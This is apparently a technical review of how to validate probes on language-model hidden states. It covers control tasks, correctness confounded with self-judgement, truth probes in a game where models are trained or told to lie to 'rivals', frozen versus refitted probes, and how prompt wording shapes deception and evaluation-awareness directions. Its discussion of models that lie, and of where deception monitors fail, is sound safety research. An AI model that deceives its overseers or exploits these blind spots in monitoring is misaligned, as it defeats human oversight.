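The best-known check on probes addresses a different worry, that a powerful probe might learn a task from its training examples even if the model represents little relevant information. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and used that label in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

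| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the network probe did equally well on the real task, but the network probe could memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. Its accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

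Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) dispute this reasoning in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that a probe is meant to estimate how much information about a label the hidden states contain. A more accurate probe gives a closer estimate, so researchers should use the most accurate one they can find, however complex. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, since its prompt-based probe reached 74% on them. A hidden state that identifies a word is enough for a probe to look up that word's random label.

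Neither approach can distinguish two labels that match on every training example. Suppose the model would endorse every true statement in a training set and reject every false one. A truth probe and an endorsement probe trained on this set would have the same weights, accuracy and selectivity, and the hidden states would contain the same amount of information about both labels.

A control can help rule out a specific alternative explanation for a probe's success, but only one that the researcher has thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed using only a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position.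 The real probes beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone does not explain their success.

### Right answers and answers the model endorses

Models tend to endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones, so a confidence probe could be reading the model's self-judgement. To separate the two, Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sorts answers into four types. Let o be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be 1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Suppose the hidden state at the end of the answer is

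x = o·c + s·j + o·s·k + noise

Here c is the direction for correctness, j is the direction for self-judgement, and k covers any effect that depends on the combination of the two.

| Type | Answer | Model's judgement | Average hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Endorses | c + j + k |
| B | Right | Rejects | c − j − k |
| C | Wrong | Endorses | −c + j − k |
| D | Wrong | Rejects | −c − j + k |

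If correctness and self-judgement always agree, the data contain only types A and D. The usual correctness direction is then the difference between their averages:

A − D = 2c + 2j

This is a mixture of a correctness part, 2c, and a self-judgement part, 2j. With all four types, a researcher can estimate the parts separately:

2c = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

2j = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2

Types B and C are the conflicts. A correctness probe should give B the higher score, and a self-judgement probe should give it to C. Along the usual direction, the average score of C exceeds that of B by

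(2c + 2j)·(2j − 2c) = 4(|j|² − |c|²)

The usual direction ranks wrong answers that the model endorses above right answers that it rejects whenever self-judgement affects the hidden state more than correctness does. For example, if the correctness vector c has length 1 and the self-judgement vector j has length 2, the difference between their scores is 12.

Lu tested this on mathematics problems and on questions about which actor played a film character. Each model answered every question eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu took one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu took the hidden states from the end of the answer, before asking whether it was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers.

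After the early layers, the usual direction mostly ranked type C answers above type B answers. A direction computed from right and wrong answers, without any self-judgement labels, did the same. When Lu computed this second direction on one subject and tested it on the other, the chance that a type C answer scored above a type B answer was between 0.57 and 0.87 in all eight cases, whereas for a correctness probe it should be below 0.5.

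The next table gives the AUROC with which each part predicted its own label on conflicts in the other subject.

| Model | Computed on | Tested on | Self-judgement part | Correctness part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Films | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films | Mathematics | 0.572 | 0.434 |
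| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics | Films | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films | Mathematics | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics | Films | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films | Mathematics | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement part carried over to the new subject every time. It also carried over to MMLU and TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.82. Differences in the answers' length or probability did not explain the pattern.

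The correctness part did worse than guessing, so it still seems to contain self-judgement. It also scored below 0.5 within a single subject in seven of eight cases. This is possibly because a yes-or-no label doesn't record how strongly the model endorses an answer. If the model typically assigns 99% to the right answers it endorses and 80% to the wrong ones, the difference between A and C still reflects self-judgement. The low scores therefore show only that this way of averaging did not isolate information about correctness. The hidden states may still contain such information separately from self-judgement.

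The selection of answers also limits the result. Llama's film data started with 17,856 questions and ended with 2,780 pairs, all from questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On these questions it judged its own answers poorly, rejecting two-thirds of the right ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed about three-quarters of its wrong answers. The 70% rule also removes answers on which self-judgement is weak but applies no similar filter for correctness, so it probably makes self-judgement look more dominant than it usually is. Lu found much the same pattern with other thresholds, but any such threshold has this effect.

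A correctness probe can still predict accuracy well on ordinary answers, where the two labels mostly agree. The cases where they disagree matter because a user most needs an independent check when the model is confident in a wrong answer. Xi and colleagues' confidence probe had the same weakness, giving higher scores to consistently wrong answers than to answers that changed.

### Truth and the expected answer

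Truth can also coincide with the answer that a model is supposed to give. In Jayabahu (2026), *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a system prompt states a secret bit, which is 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on allies is also a prescribed-answer probe. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Four trials with made-up scores show the consequence:

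| Speaker | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The probe is perfect on the allies. On the rivals, it gives the lower score to the trial with a true bit of 1 and the higher score to the trial with a prescribed answer of 1, so its AUROC is 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer.

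The two AUROCs always sum to one, whatever the model or layer. AUROC compares every rival trial whose true bit is 1 with every rival trial whose true bit is 0. A pair counts towards the AUROC for truth if the trial whose true bit is 1 has the higher score, and towards the AUROC for the prescribed answer if the other trial does. A tie adds half to each. Every pair therefore contributes one in total, so an AUROC of 0.3 for truth is the same result as 0.7 for the prescribed answer.

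A truth probe that ignores the word "not" ranks negated statements backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that in layers 4–10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. These probes were therefore nearly perfect detectors of whether the city and country matched. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled negation.

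Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. Each trial's prompt set a new letter code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe couldn't succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write. At the final layer, the probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 in every run on the same hidden states. A linear probe could therefore still recover the truth, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide it.

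The second probe was trained on both allies and rivals and had to fit the true bit for both, so it is not just the first probe with its sign reversed. Reversing the first probe would correct its ranking of rivals but make it rank allies wrongly. Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's scores on new ally trials, so that probe probably works for both groups, but this is untested.

Training on allies alone doesn't always produce a reversed probe. One version of Llama-3.1-8B and one of Mistral-7B told allies the truth but gave every rival the same answer, whatever the secret bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Perhaps the reversed probes follow the answer the model is about to give, not the one the task calls for. In a model that always plays the game correctly, those two answers are also the same, so we can't tell from the Gemma result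 which one the probes follow.

The comparison is also limited because the probe trained on both groups had 700 examples, the ally-trained probe had about 350, and Jayabahu didn't compare them with equal amounts of data. Each AUROC comes from only about 150 rival trials, so even a perfect score might not hold on new trials. We can't calculate exact confidence intervals without the missing class counts.

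Above all, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. The probe could read the bit by layer 4. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe then did no better than chance up to layer 16 before rising to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model learned to lie reliably in that version, so it could not test the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000. Being able to read the bit also doesn't show that the model uses it, and steering along the new probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 Gemma answers truthful.

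### Frozen and refitted probes

Retraining a probe in each condition can make the model appear to change when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 versions of the instruction about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to an order to lie on every request. One version served as a reference. On the other 14, probes retrained on ally trials had AUROCs for truth between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, which made it look as if some wordings had reversed what the model represented. A probe trained on the reference version and not retrained scored between 0.875 and 1.000.

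The gap between the refitted and frozen probes was largest under the strictest wording. Both were 100% accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. They read identical hidden states, so the difference came entirely from the probes. The model's behaviour doesn't explain why the refitted probes' scores varied so much across wordings. Under two of the wordings, it lied to rivals about 80% of the time, yet the refitted probe scored 0.998 under one and 0.080 under the other.

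A frozen probe can mislead in the opposite way, by failing when the information is still present. When Jayabahu applied directions learned on the stated bit to the version where the model had to infer it, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24, so the information was present along a different direction. Refitting can hide such a change because the probe learns the new direction. It can also make a change appear where there is none, if the probe learns a different label that coincides with truth in its training data.

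The same choice arises when researchers follow a model through training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) probed for the item a prompt had paired with each name. During post-training, a frozen probe's accuracy changed differently from that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint. In *Represented but misread* (2026), however, probes for a text's authorship worked nearly as well when moved between the base and final versions of several models. Researchers therefore need to test whether a probe transfers between checkpoints.

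### The prompt behind a direction

The prompt used to collect a probe's training data also affects what the probe learns. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained some probes on bare statements and others on statements that followed "Is the following correct?". For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B, the two probe directions were almost at right angles. Probes trained on bare statements also did much worse in some layers when the question was present, which is stronger evidence than the angle between the directions. Directions from differently worded questions were closely aligned, so asking for a judgement mattered more than the exact wording.

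Deception probes depend on the prompt even more. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 of them on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0%.

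The prompt can determine whether larger models appear to have more of a property. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The usual method computes a direction by subtracting the average hidden state under prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average under prompts that announce a test. Noël combined six wordings of each kind into 36 pairs and kept the task text identical. Directions computed from the same pair on different halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of 0.375.

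The scores changed too. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between evaluation awareness and model size was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between the models. That percentage depends on the wordings Noël chose and is based on only four models, but the correlation with size also changed sign in two other model families.

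In the data used to score these directions, whether an example is a test also tends to coincide with its format. Most of the test examples are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the examples of ordinary use are real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction could score well by detecting the format. Noël also built directions from randomly reassigned labels, which should carry no information about testing. These directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that an earlier study published for its real directions.

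### What the checks cost

Random labels are the easiest check to run, because researchers can reuse the hidden states they have already stored. Noël drew 200 sets of random labels and compared each published score with the average and spread of the scores from those sets. This comparison shows how high a meaningless direction can score, but it doesn't identify what a higher-scoring direction measures.

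Comparing frozen and refitted probes also takes little work if researchers save the original probe. They have to pick a reference condition, and a different one might give different results. Jayabahu did not test this possibility.

Varying the prompt requires new runs of the model. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably takes about nine pairs of wordings, whereas studies normally use one. The estimate assumes that models differ as much as published scores suggest. Noël measured smaller differences among the Qwen2.5 models, and ranking those models reliably would require more test items no matter how many wordings were used.

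Researchers also need to check how a model behaves before interpreting its probe. The Llama model that gave rivals a constant answer appeared to lie 46.5% of the time, because its fixed answer was sometimes true by luck. Splitting the rate by the true bit revealed this, since the answer was true in every rival trial with one value and false in every rival trial with the other. Jayabahu also found an apparent difference between a Llama model trained to lie, whose probe scored 0.000, and one told to lie, whose probe scored at least 0.985, but the model told to lie did so less reliably. Among other model families, eight pairs behaved identically, and both probes scored 0.000 in each pair. Matching models by behaviour means discarding those that have no counterpart.

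The most direct check is to collect examples on which the labels disagree, but this can take many examples. If two labels agree on a share p of examples, finding n disagreements takes about n/(1 − p) examples. Finding 25 takes about 100 examples if the labels agree 75% of the time, 500 if they agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. If they always agree, no amount of data is enough. Lu needed about 143,000 answers about films from OLMo-3-7B to obtain 249 confident conflicts.

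For a probe trained to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones, researchers can estimate p without training anything. On trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie, the instruction and the model's actual lying agree with frequency

p = ½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 12% of the time when instructed to be honest and 69% of the time when instructed to deceive, so the rate at which it followed instructions, p, averaged about 0.785. Gemma-2-9B always followed both instructions, so p was 1 and the labels for lying could not be separated from the labels for the instruction.

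Adding training examples in which the named property conflicts with an alternative rules out only that alternative. Lampinen and colleagues, for instance, included opposite-day examples, but their probe still reversed in later conversations. For a deception monitor, the examples must also include lies that researchers have already identified. Developers who have never caught their model lying have no such examples, and Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.
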